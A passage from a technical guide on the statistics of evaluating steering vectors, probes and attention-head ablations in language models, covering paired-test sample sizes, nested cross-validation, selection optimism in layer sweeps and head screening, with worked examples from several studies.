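The confirmation set must be large enough to distinguish the expected gain from noise. The steered and unsteered models answer the same questions, so the relevant noise is in the difference on each question. That difference is 1 if steering turns a failure into a success, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of items:

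$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad \sigma_D^2 = d - \delta^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the true gain, $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the differences, and $d$ is the share of items whose outcome changes. The first $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the second is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gain (80% power). The square of their sum is 7.85.

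Suppose steering turns 12.5% of the questions from failure to success and 7.5% from success to failure. The gain is 5 points and 20% of outcomes change, so

$$N = \frac{7.85 \times (0.20 - 0.0025)}{0.0025} \approx 620$$

| Share of items that change | 2-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 860 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 620 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 2,610 | 930 |

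Simulations in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) are consistent with the first entry. When 10% of outcomes changed, a test had about 25% power to detect a 2-point gain with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000.

The same formula can give the smallest gain that a test set of a given size can reliably detect. In one comparison in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), 35 of 200 answers changed, 18 one way and 17 the other. With that many answers and changes, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 8.3 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

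$\delta$ should be the smallest gain that would matter rather than the gain measured on the selection set, which is inflated. If a team measures a gain of 8 points on the selection set and plans for the same gain on held-out data, with 20% of outcomes changing, it will set aside 237 items. If the true gain is 5 points, the team will have only a 41% chance of detecting it.

The team can estimate $d$ from its selection set and correct a bad estimate later. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how medical statisticians do this. Partway through a trial, they count the pairs whose outcomes differ without looking at which treatment did better. A steering team could have its script print only the number of changed answers on the first few hundred confirmation items, then add items if necessary.

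Sample-size calculators designed for separate samples are risky here because they can lead to using too few items. Kotawala considers two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.30$ between their results. Taking the per-model sample size from three common tools or formulas and multiplying it by $1-\rho$ gives 515 items, but the correct number is 1,028.

All of this assumes that the items are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors of three language-model tests whose questions come in related groups, and got values 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the usual formula gives. The number of items needed grows with the square of this ratio, so if the largest ratio also applied to a paired difference, a team would need about nine times as many items.

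### Sharing a limited supply

Questions in the confirmation set can't be used to choose the setting. Suppose the team has 800 questions left after computing its vector and wants to choose among 32 layers whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. With unlimited selection data, the chosen layer would be 4.1 points better than the average layer. The next table applies the earlier formulas, assuming that success rates are near 70% and that steering changes 20% of answers.

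| Selection / confirmation items | Winner's true lead, noise correlation 0.9 | Winner's true lead, independent noise | Smallest gain detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 740 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 180 / 620 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 400 / 400 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 |

If the layers mostly get the same questions right, 180 selection items are nearly as good as 400. If their chance errors are independent, as they might be for very different prompts, selecting on only 180 items loses about half of the available gain. The confirmation score will be unbiased in either case, but in the second it will be the score of a mediocre setting. The team may then conclude that steering doesn't work when the search had too little data to find the right layer.

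A team can also reduce the amount of data it needs. Mean-difference vectors sometimes need few examples, and Ye and colleagues used only 16 prompts for each of theirs. A team can also reuse a setting chosen on other data. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was much the same across many of their datasets, so they fixed layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. If the layer is already fixed in this way, a team can use almost all of a small new dataset for fitting and confirmation.

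When a model samples its answers at random, asking each question several times also reduces the variance of its average score. In an example of Miller's with right-or-wrong scoring and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce this variance by a third and four reduce it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many repeats are used, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the set.

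### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

With a few hundred items, any three-way split may leave every part too small. Nested cross-validation lets each item serve in different roles at different times. It goes as follows:

1. Divide the items into, say, five outer folds, keeping related items together.
2. Set one outer fold aside. On the other four, run the whole search with an inner cross-validation: fit every candidate on part of the data, score it on the rest, rotate the parts, and average.
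3. Take the candidate with the best inner average, refit it on all four folds, and score it once on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat with each outer fold in turn and average the five outer scores.

The outer folds may well choose different layers, so the average doesn't belong to any one layer. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) makes this precise. Let $A_\lambda$ be the procedure that fits a probe with setting $\lambda$, and let $e_T(\lambda)$ be its cross-validation error on a training set $T$. Choosing the best setting defines a new procedure:

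$$\lambda^*(T) = \arg\min_\lambda e_T(\lambda), \qquad A^*(T) = A_{\lambda^*(T)}(T)$$

Selection makes the winner's own cross-validation error, $e_T(\lambda^*(T))$, too low on average as an estimate of the error of $A^*$, though people commonly report it as that error. The outer loop estimates the error of $A^*$, including the search, on a training set slightly smaller than the full one. To get a probe for use, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) runs the selection once more on all the data. This leaves no held-out data for testing the final probe, so the nested estimate is a prediction of its performance.

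*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a variant with random splits for the outer loop. The study gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming tasks and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, before it wrote any code. From these activations, a probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests. There were 40 candidate settings, which combined eight layers (29 to 36) with five strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large probe weights.

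Di Cicco drew 50 random splits, each with 80% of the tasks for training and 20% for testing. Within every training part, a five-fold cross-validation chose the layer and the regularisation together. Di Cicco then refitted the chosen probe on the whole training part and scored it once on the test part. The average AUC was 0.881. The choice of layer varied considerably:

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
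|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Reporting 0.881 as the AUC of layer 30 would be wrong, because 34 of the 50 splits chose another layer. This variation did little harm, since the layers' cross-validated AUCs ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878, but it makes the study poor evidence that layer 30 is special. A baseline that used only prompt length reached an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco tuned the baseline's regularisation inside the same kind of splits, so the comparison is between whole procedures.

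Di Cicco's interval of ±0.008 around the 0.881 describes how much the result varies between splits of the same 444 tasks. Baygin and colleagues warn against reading such a spread as uncertainty about new data. A standard approximation of that uncertainty, for an AUC of this size with 178 passes and 266 failures, gives roughly ±0.03. Nesting also accounts only for the choices made inside it. Di Cicco decided beforehand to record only the last eight layers, and the best results were at the shallow end of that range, so an earlier layer might have done better.

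The search took 50 × (5 × 40 + 1), or 10,050, probe fits, which run quickly once the activations are on disk. Steering takes more compute per candidate because the model has to generate text. But if the vectors come from a separate fitting set and stay fixed, the team needs to run each candidate on each question only once. It can then store the scores and use them to calculate the results for every nested split.

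Whether nesting is worthwhile depends on the purpose. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites experiments in which plain cross-validation overstated accuracy more as the search grew. The overstatement was largest with sample sizes in the low hundreds. Nesting removed it but made the estimate noisier. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that someone who only wants to pick the best method can often skip nesting, because a bias of about the same size for every method doesn't change their ranking.

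### What a holdout from the same source can miss

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied a very small transformer that answers questions about cause and effect in artificial worlds. In some of these worlds, a confounder makes the correlation misleading, and the model follows the correlation even though its activations contain the causal structure. Xun trained a detector on the activations to switch on a steering vector only in those worlds.

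Xun calibrated the detector on 40 worlds, split 24/8/8. On the validation worlds, it had no false positives and caught half the cases that needed steering. Xun then tested it on new worlds, with every pass threshold fixed in advance. It fired on 6.9% to 7.3% of generations from ordinary worlds, above the 2% limit. It never fired on the 2,400 generations from confounded worlds, which were the ones that needed steering.

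The false alarms may have gone unnoticed because the validation set was small. Nine of the 40 calibration worlds were positive cases, so a validation set of eight would contain about six ordinary worlds. A detector that fires on 7% of ordinary cases will stay silent on six independent ones about two times in three. The small validation set is a less convincing explanation for why the detector missed all 50 confounded worlds in the test. Xun's explanation is that the detector had learned what the unusual calibration worlds looked like, not what makes steering necessary. A larger holdout from the same source would have caught the false alarms, but it might not have revealed that the detector had learned the wrong thing.

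The failure was also easy to misread. Xun first logged that the steering had changed behaviour without any benefit. Records of individual generations then showed that the model had not been steered in the confounded worlds, so the errors were its own. Xun therefore recommends reporting how often a detector fires on the data it is meant for. In a second experiment, Xun removed the detector and steered every time. The model's bias towards the misleading correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.26, but the target was 0.08, so the steering was also too weak.

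A team that expects to use its method under new conditions can set aside two confirmation sets and leave them unused until the search is over. One should come from the same source as the selection set, to test whether the gain holds on data the search did not use. The other should come from the intended conditions of use, to test whether the gain also holds there.

Separate data cannot correct a systematic error in the scoring either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities when no policy could improve employment over random assignment. When a predictive model was used to fill in the unseen outcomes, the estimated gains were still around 60%. Their theoretical examples show that false gains can persist even when separate samples are used to choose the policy and to train the model that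 evaluates it. An automated judge can cause the same problem in a steering study. If it counts vague answers as admissions of ignorance, the search will favour settings that make the model vague, and those settings will also score well on the confirmation set. The team can check for this by having people label a sample of the confirmation answers.

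## Choosing the layer of a probe

The layer is often the first setting a team searches over, because trying every layer takes so little compute. A single pass over each labelled text produces the activations of all the model's layers. In a layer sweep, the team fits a small probe at each layer and plots the scores against depth. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell false answers from true ones on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scoring every layer took about 30 seconds on one GPU for 5,000 examples.

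### Ways to turn the curve into one layer

A team can choose the layer with the highest test score. This shows where the probe did best in hindsight and gives a reference point for judging other selection rules, but the winning score is biased upward because the team used the same test data to choose the layer.

Choosing the layer with the highest score on a separate validation set keeps the choice from inflating the test score. This requires setting aside labelled data, and if the validation set is small, the choice can be erratic. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* compared a pretrained network called LUNA with a copy that had random weights. The measured benefit of pretraining was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because several layers had nearly equal validation scores and the two runs picked different ones.

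Cross-validation on the training data makes a separate validation set unnecessary, though the team still needs a test set for the number it reports.

A fixed rule, such as "use the middle layer", needs no labels and adds no optimism, provided the team adopts it before seeing the curve. However, the chosen layer may be a poor one. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 language models for whether an answer was correct. The best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network in the eight models with at least a billion parameters, but it was the last layer in the three GPT-2 models. A rule learned from the larger models would therefore have failed on GPT-2.

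The team can also avoid choosing a single layer. Lee and colleagues rank the layers by cross-validation within the training data, fit a probe at each of the top five, and average the five predictions. The result depends less on which layer happened to come first, but it can't support a claim about one particular layer. They compared this method with several others, averaging over three models and three datasets:

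| Rule | AUC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of probes at all layers | 0.944 |
| Best layer in hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average of probes at the top five layers | 0.954 |

The middle layer scored within 0.011 of the best layer in hindsight. The true gap is probably smaller, because picking the best layer after seeing the scores inflates its score. Always using the last layer led to a much larger gap.

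A fixed layer can also make a comparison unfair if only one method has to use it. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built probes from a few logic gates, such as AND and OR, applied to sparse-autoencoder features. Their probes could use features from every token and all 42 layers of a Gemma model, while the baseline probes used only the last token at layer 20. The best five-gate probes scored 1.17 percentage points below a standard probe that used all 16,000 features of layer 20. When both had to use layer 20 and the last token, the gap grew to 7.64 points.

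### What the measurements varied

Several papers from 2026 report how much selection raised their probe scores. The largest increases were in networks that process electrical recordings of the brain (EEG), not in language models.

| Study | Design | Data | Layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* | Best layer on test against best on validation | 159 to 2,600 test recordings | 12 in one model; others not given | 0.034 on average, 0.191 at most |
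| *Character Information in Language Models* | Peak against layer chosen on other folds | About 800 examples per task | 12 | 0.001 to 0.019 per task |
| Lee and colleagues | Nested cross-validation | 4,135 to 20,000 examples | All, about 30 per model | At most 0.010 |
| Spanioli and David | Best number of features on test against best on validation | 100 validation and 99 to 3,975 test examples per task | Not searched | 0 to 0.014 |
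| Cho and colleagues | Fixed number of directions against nested choice | 817 questions | Not searched | +0.005 and −0.026 |

The last two rows have little bearing on choosing a layer, because Spanioli and David varied the number of features that a probe could use. Their figure of up to 1.4 points probably also consists mainly of regret (the loss from a worse choice) rather than optimism. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points for a score on 100 validation examples and 0.6 points for a score on 3,975 test examples, the number in ten of the 24 tasks. Choosing on validation data was therefore much noisier than choosing on test data.

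The top five methods kept their order, but the bottom three reversed, although the paper describes the ordering as unchanged. Those three scored 79.6%, 79.3% and 78.5% with test selection, and 78.2%, 78.4% and 78.5% with validation selection. Differences of 0.3 points matter little, but a bias of about one point is enough to reorder methods this close.

Cho and colleagues say in their main text that they used nested cross-validation to choose both the layer and the dimension, meaning the number of directions the probe keeps from the activations. But the protocol in their appendix searches only the dimension, over ten values, and compares the nested score with the score at a fixed dimension of 8. A fixed setting has no selection optimism to remove, so the comparison shows only whether searching for a dimension beats using 8. For GPT-2-Large, searching scored 0.026 higher. Cho and colleagues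 interpret this negative "bias" as a sign that their standard scores are conservative, but a simpler explanation is that 8 was a poor choice for this model. Elsewhere they report an AUC for GPT-2-Large of 0.786 with five directions and 0.761 with eight.

The estimate in *Character Information in Language Models* does vary the layer. The study tested 16 language models on 11 spelling tasks, using three folds with each word in only one fold. For each held-out fold, it chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. The study acknowledges that the probes that produced those accuracies had trained partly on the held-out fold, so it could slightly underestimate the optimism.

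Lee and colleagues state their bound of 0.010 in a single sentence of the main text and don't list the choices made in the inner loop. Their comparison of rules allows a rough check of the bound, since the best layer in hindsight beat the middle layer by 0.011 on average. That difference includes both the optimism and any real advantage of the better layer, so the average optimism from choosing a layer can hardly have been more than 0.011.

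### Why the effect ranges from almost nothing to 0.19

Sample size explains much of the range, even within the EEG study. The average gaps below come from the study's results for each dataset, which cover pretrained and random versions of six models. The last column applies the earlier formula for equally good candidates whose scores vary independently by chance, assuming 12 layers per model and typical scores for each dataset. If the recordings are independent, this column gives a rough upper bound on the average optimism.

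| Dataset | Test recordings | Average gap | Ceiling on optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159 | 0.075 | 0.057 |
| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement) | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Lee2019 (imagined movement) | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

On the two larger datasets, the gaps are similar to those in the language-model studies. The gap on APAVA would be too large for optimism to explain if the 159 recordings were independent, but they are five-second pieces from only four people. All the pieces from one person have the same label, so the evidence is closer to four items than to 159. The validation recordings came from other people, so a layer that worked well on them could do badly on the test group, which adds regret to the gap.

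One APAVA result seems to be mostly regret. For a network called LuMamba, the best layer on the test set beat the output layer by 0.006, while the layer chosen on validation data scored 0.139 below the output layer. Nobody selected the output layer for its score, so the 0.139 gap can't come from picking the highest of several noisy scores. The validation data probably led to a bad choice of layer, though with four people even this is uncertain.

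Because neighbouring layers are similar, a sweep over 30 of them gives far fewer than 30 independent chances of a high score by luck. This reduces the optimism in the best layer's score. On one of Lee and colleagues' datasets, for example, the top five layers of a Qwen model were 17 to 21, all with an AUC above 0.93.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the bias Cho and colleagues might have found if they had tested the choice of layer. Their probe on a 28-layer Qwen model had an AUC of 0.94 on 817 pairs of answers, which implies a standard error of about 0.006. Choosing the best of 28 equally good layers would add about 0.012 to the AUC if the layers' errors were independent, and about 0.004 if their correlation were 0.9. They are probably right that the bias is negligible for this model, though their test doesn't establish it.

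With a small test set, equally good layers produce a jagged curve with a convincing peak, but if the measured curve is nearly flat, the best-scoring layer can't have gained much from luck. On average, the peak's height above the average layer equals the best-scoring layer's true lead plus its optimism, so a reader can use that height as an upper estimate of the optimism. The eight layers in Di Cicco's study of code correctness scored so alike that choosing among them could have added only a few thousandths to the score. This is a good reason to publish the whole curve, as *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* recommends.

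When a probe's score varies little across layers, the choice of best layer is unreliable even if the score itself is accurate. Two studies probed Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Lee and colleagues found the best layer to be 16, with an AUC of 0.940, and Cho and colleagues found it to be 23, with an AUC of 0.92. The studies regularised their probes differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. But a reader who saw only one of these results could easily conclude that the model represents truth at one particular depth.

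### Claims about where the peak is

A small bias can reverse a conclusion that depends on a small difference. Papers often claim that a middle layer carries more information than the output layer. If a team picks the layer with the highest test score, and the output layer is one of the candidates, the comparison can only show a middle layer winning or a tie, whatever the network is like.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* made this comparison in 36 combinations of model, dataset and initial weights. In nine of them, a middle layer won when the layer was chosen on test data but lost by more than 0.01 when it was chosen on validation data. Five of the nine were on APAVA, and four were on the larger datasets, where the average gap was less than 0.02. In those four, the middle layer's apparent advantage was between 0.005 and 0.028, so a modest bias was enough to create it.

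When the layer was chosen on validation data, a middle layer still performed best in 11 combinations. The largest advantage, 0.202, was in a network built for the study. The same network with random weights showed an advantage of 0.183, so nearly all of the peak came from the architecture rather than from training. Choosing the layer on validation data would not have revealed this.

Comparisons between models have a related problem, because a deeper model offers more layers to choose from. *Character Information in Language Models* tested whether spelling information grows with model size. The preliminary runs probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. The final version probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. The authors had decided in advance to restate their preliminary results if the optimism averaged more than 0.03 and rose clearly with depth.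 It averaged no more than 0.03 and did not clearly rise with depth.

That study also shows why "the best layer" may not mean the same thing in two models. When the prompt asked for a word's last letter, probe accuracy had an early bump about a tenth of the way through the network and a second rise in the later half. The bump was similar in models of every size, but the later rise was much stronger in large ones. Selection could therefore pick a layer from the early bump in a small model and from the later rise in a large one. The study repeated its analysis separately on early and late layers and found growth with model size only in the late ones.

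### When optimism works against the claim

Selecting on test data can be harmless if a high score would count against the author's conclusion. The EEG study compared its six networks with a simple baseline that uses only signal strength in five frequency bands. On the two imagined-movement datasets, no network beat the baseline, even with each network's best layer chosen on the test set. The best network scored 0.343 on one dataset, where the baseline scored at least 0.484, and 0.708 on the other, where the baseline scored at least 0.733. Choosing the layers without the test set could not have raised the networks' scores, so selecting on it makes this negative result more convincing.

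In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained to detect unanswerable questions on some datasets works on others, using six language models. A question may be unanswerable because a maths problem lacks a number, a passage lacks the answer, or nobody knows the answer. In one analysis, they trained a probe on all the datasets but one and reported the layer that did best on the one left out. They argue that choosing the layer this way raises the transfer scores, so it can't explain why transfer looks weak.

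The argument is sound for that analysis, because if the layer with the best transfer score transfers poorly, every other layer did at least as badly on the same data. It doesn't necessarily apply to the paper's main comparison, which used one layer per model, chosen by its average score within datasets. A model counted as showing "dissociation" if its transfer score averaged 0.65 or less, or was at least 0.20 below its within-dataset score. Choosing a layer by its within-dataset score inflates that score but doesn't maximise the transfer score, so any bias in the difference between the two favours the claim of weak transfer.

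They also tried choosing the layer using only the training dataset, with no target labels. Dissociation then appeared in all six models, up from four. This fits the idea that using target labels had made transfer look better, but it isn't a clean test, because the original rule used target labels without maximising transfer.

The choice of layer mattered far more than the optimistic bias. When Kamiński and colleagues added two datasets to the average, the chosen layer changed in three of the six models. The AUC for transfer between the maths problems and one set of passages ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at the original layers and from 0.38 to 0.94 at the new ones. Scores within datasets are high at many layers, so small changes in the data can change which layer scores highest, and the new layer may transfer very differently. They conclude that it is still unresolved whether models' representations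 separate questions that nobody can answer from the other kinds.

They also tested whether probes trained on single questions can tell when a conversation still lacks the information needed for an answer. At their best layers, these probes had AUCs between 0.774 and 0.845 across four models, while probes trained on conversations scored at least 0.885 at every layer. The choice of layer therefore can't have produced the difference.

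Even here, the argument supports only a claim about how well the original probe works. At the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the single-question probes had AUCs between 0.20 and 0.55. A probe with an AUC of 0.20 fails as a detector, but it ranks 80% of pairs the wrong way round, so reversing its output would give an AUC of 0.80. To argue that two tasks share no information, a team would have to check the layer whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction, because checking only the layer with the highest AUC could miss a strong reversed signal.

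## Choosing attention heads and features to intervene on

Neuroscientists faced the problem of selecting components long before interpretability researchers began ablating attention heads. Functional MRI measures activity in about 100,000 small blocks of brain tissue (voxels). A team can measure how strongly a brain region prefers one kind of picture to another by picking the voxels that show the preference and then measuring its size in those voxels. If the team uses the same scans for both steps, the measured preference is too large, because some voxels were picked partly due to noise. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found the error in 57 of them. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude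 that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted number.

The distortion from double dipping can be very large, though. In one experiment, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels that differed between any two conditions in the full data, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even runs. The classifier identified both the type of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, but it did about as well on random numbers. When they selected the voxels using only the training runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier still identified the type of object about 75% of the time, but it could no longer identify the judgement.

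Attention heads in a language model are analogous to voxels in brain imaging, and prompts are analogous to scans. New scans are expensive, but a researcher can run a model on as many new prompts as a program can generate. This makes double dipping much easier to avoid in a language model, unless the prompts come from a small, hand-written dataset.

### Ablating every head in GPT-2

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt lists four words, then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. A program generated 200 prompts. Before measuring any head, Huang assigned 100 to a selection set and 100 to a confirmation set.

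Huang set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because GPT-2 got 99.5% of the prompts right, and zeroing a head could make the right word much less likely without changing any answers.

The five heads with the largest effects on the selection set had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the confirmation set. (A nat is a unit of natural logarithm; a fall of 0.412 multiplies the probability of the right word by 0.66.) Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose effects averaged 0.029 nats. But four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, and early heads might matter more because all later layers depend on them. So Huang drew another 1,000 sets that excluded the chosen heads but had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. These averaged 0.051 nats,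 and none of the 2,000 control sets reached 0.412.

Huang doesn't give the chosen heads' effect on the selection set, but the rank correlation of 0.974 between the heads' effects on the two sets allows a rough estimate of the optimism. Under the normal model, the correlation between effects measured on two sets of equal size is $h^2$, the share of a measured lead that is real. The five heads' true lead over the average head was about 0.38 nats, so their measured lead on the selection set was probably about 0.39, and the optimism about 0.01. The optimism could be somewhat higher, because the heads with the largest effects may also be the noisiest, but selection still barely mattered for this result.

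A stronger claim did not hold up as well. Huang wanted to know whether the five heads matter for copying in particular, and so ablated them on addition problems too. Their effect on copying was larger by only 0.139 nats, which means that ablating them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27 nats. Among random sets of heads, about 8% showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 examples per task, having committed to reporting the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, with p = 0.274. A smaller model, DistilGPT2, gave a clearer result:

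| Average effect (nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads, confirmation set | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Chosen heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus addition | 0.011 | 0.023 |

The weak result for GPT-2 isn't surprising, because Huang chose the heads for their effect on copying alone. That rule also selects heads that matter for almost every task, and those heads will still matter on new prompts. To look for heads specific to copying, a team could rank heads by the difference between their effects on the two tasks in the selection set, then test that difference on the confirmation set.

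### An error that new prompts would not reveal

Huang also audited some existing ablation code and found that it did not ablate heads at all. In GPT-2 small, the output of an attention layer at each token is a sum over its 12 heads:

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the list of 64 numbers that head $h$ produces, and the matrix $W_h$ turns it into the 768 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. To ablate head 3, a program should set $z_3$ to zero. The faulty code summed the heads' outputs first and then set 64 of the 768 entries to zero. Each entry mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of head 3's.

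The faulty and correct effects had a correlation of 0.057 across the 144 heads, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. The lists didn't overlap on DistilGPT2 either.

A confirmation set would probably not have exposed the mistake, because deleting 64 entries from a layer's output does affect the model, and the effect should recur on new prompts. The five wrong "heads" might even have beaten random controls run through the same code. Huang did not try the faulty code on the held-out prompts, so these are predictions. Testing the code itself does catch such an error. Huang's tests check that the ablation zeroes the intended numbers and leaves the others unchanged, and that removing it restores the model's original output.

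### Screening hundreds of heads

Larger models have more heads, and ablating each one on many prompts takes more computing time. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, narrowed down the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B with a cheaper measure before ablating any. The task was again copying: a prompt lists pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeats one of the letters, and the model should favour the matching colour over the other two. Erramilli fixed four steps in advance and used separate prompts for finding, fitting and confirming the heads:

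1. Rank all 784 heads by how much more attention they pay to the right value than to the wrong ones.
2. Ablate each of the top 32 heads separately.
3. Choose the final heads, at most two per layer, by a cautious estimate of each head's effect. This gave eight heads in six layers.
4. Ablate the eight heads together on 256 new prompts, and compare the result with ablating eight control heads.

The cautious estimate in step 3 comes from resampling the prompts many times, recomputing the head's effect each time, and taking a value near the bottom of the range. This lowers the rank of a head whose high average depends on a few prompts, so a head is less likely to be selected by chance.

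Each control head came from the same layer as the head it was matched to and had an output of similar size, but attended little to the right value. Erramilli chose the controls without using their measured effects. Ablating the eight selected heads lowered the model's preference for the right value by 3.45 logits, compared with 0.17 for the controls. A fall of 3.45 logits makes the right value about 30 times less likely relative to the wrong ones.

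Unlike Huang's 1,000 draws, Erramilli's single control panel doesn't show how much the result depends on which control heads are used. But another panel would need an effect 20 times as large as this one's to match the selected heads. A more serious limit is that Erramilli used only the prompts on which Qwen already preferred the right value by a clear margin, about 85% of those generated, so the result may not hold for the rest.

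Screening by attention can also miss heads that matter without attending to the answer. Ranking heads one at a time may not give the best set, because some heads compensate when others are missing. Erramilli measured the effects of combinations of the eight heads and used half of the combinations to predict the rest. Adding up a separate effect for each head gave an average error of 0.121 logits. Allowing for interactions between pairs of heads reduced it to 0.040.

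### When the ranking measures something else

In Erramilli's procedure, attention only decided which heads to test. Inference-time intervention chooses heads by probe accuracy alone, without checking that steering them works.

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a case where this ranking was almost no help in choosing heads. They wanted to make Qwen3-8B follow instructions, such as answering in lowercase, when the prompt did not contain them. For each of five instructions, they trained a probe on each of the model's 1,152 heads to tell prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. On 40 validation examples, between 643 and 745 heads per instruction scored 100%. The method needed only 48, so the choice among them depended on how the software broke ties. A program that keeps tied heads in their original order, for instance, would take all 48 from the earliest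 layers.

A larger validation set would separate some of the tied heads, because a probe that is right 98% of the time still has a 45% chance of getting all 40 examples right. But the ranking would probably remain a poor guide to which heads to intervene on, because a probe can distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their wording alone.

Steering the 48 heads produced successful answers 3.2% of the time on average, the same as no steering. Adding a mean-difference vector to the whole residual stream reached 38.0%. Cai and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the same 200 questions they used for scoring, which inflates the 38.0%. But with 15 settings to choose from, the formula for equally good candidates puts this inflation at about 6 points at most, far less than the 34.8-point gap between the two methods.

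They suggest that the uninformative probes help explain the failure, citing an instruction to end with a fixed sentence, for which 650 heads had perfect probes but steering never worked. This is weak evidence about the choice of heads, because no other internal method worked on that instruction either. Steering several random sets of 48 tied heads would be a better test. If some sets worked on new questions and others did not, tie-breaking would be at least part of the cause.

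Ranking sets of heads by their average measured effect can select the wrong set when the goal is a consistent effect across prompts. Erramilli tried to lower GPT-2's preference for the right name in a sentence by a fixed amount, using sets of heads known to affect that choice. If the target is one logit, a set that lowers the preference by one logit on every prompt is better than a set that alternates between zero and two, but both have the same average effect. Erramilli used the same measurements to predict each set's average effect and, separately, its average distance from the target. Choosing by predicted distance instead of by predicted average effect reduced the error on new prompts from 1.076 to 0.833.

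With no intervention, the error would have been only 0.750. In a follow-up on new prompts, Erramilli included no intervention among the options and used a target of one logit, the only target at which the distance method had done better than both alternatives in the pilot. The method had an error of 0.891, against 1.000 with no intervention. Using new prompts prevented the choice of target from inflating this result, but did not make the result apply to other targets. At half a logit, the method's error was 46% higher than with no intervention. Any search over interventions should therefore include no intervention as a candidate.

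### Do feature scores predict the effect of steering?

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features per layer, too many to steer one by one. Researchers usually rank the features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour and intervene on the top-ranked ones.

This can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose two features always fire together, but the model uses only the second one to produce its answer. Both have the same correlation with the answer, yet changing the first has no effect. No statistic based on ordinary prompts can distinguish them, because the prompts never show one feature without the other. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point. As an alternative, they rank features by a quantity that uses the model's own gradients:

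$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

$H$ is the activations, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes to them, and $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt.

Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to the feature's activity was correct in only 17% to 35%. That is worse than guessing, but the comparison is a little unfair because the probe used only the last token of the prompt. Many features never fire there, so the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

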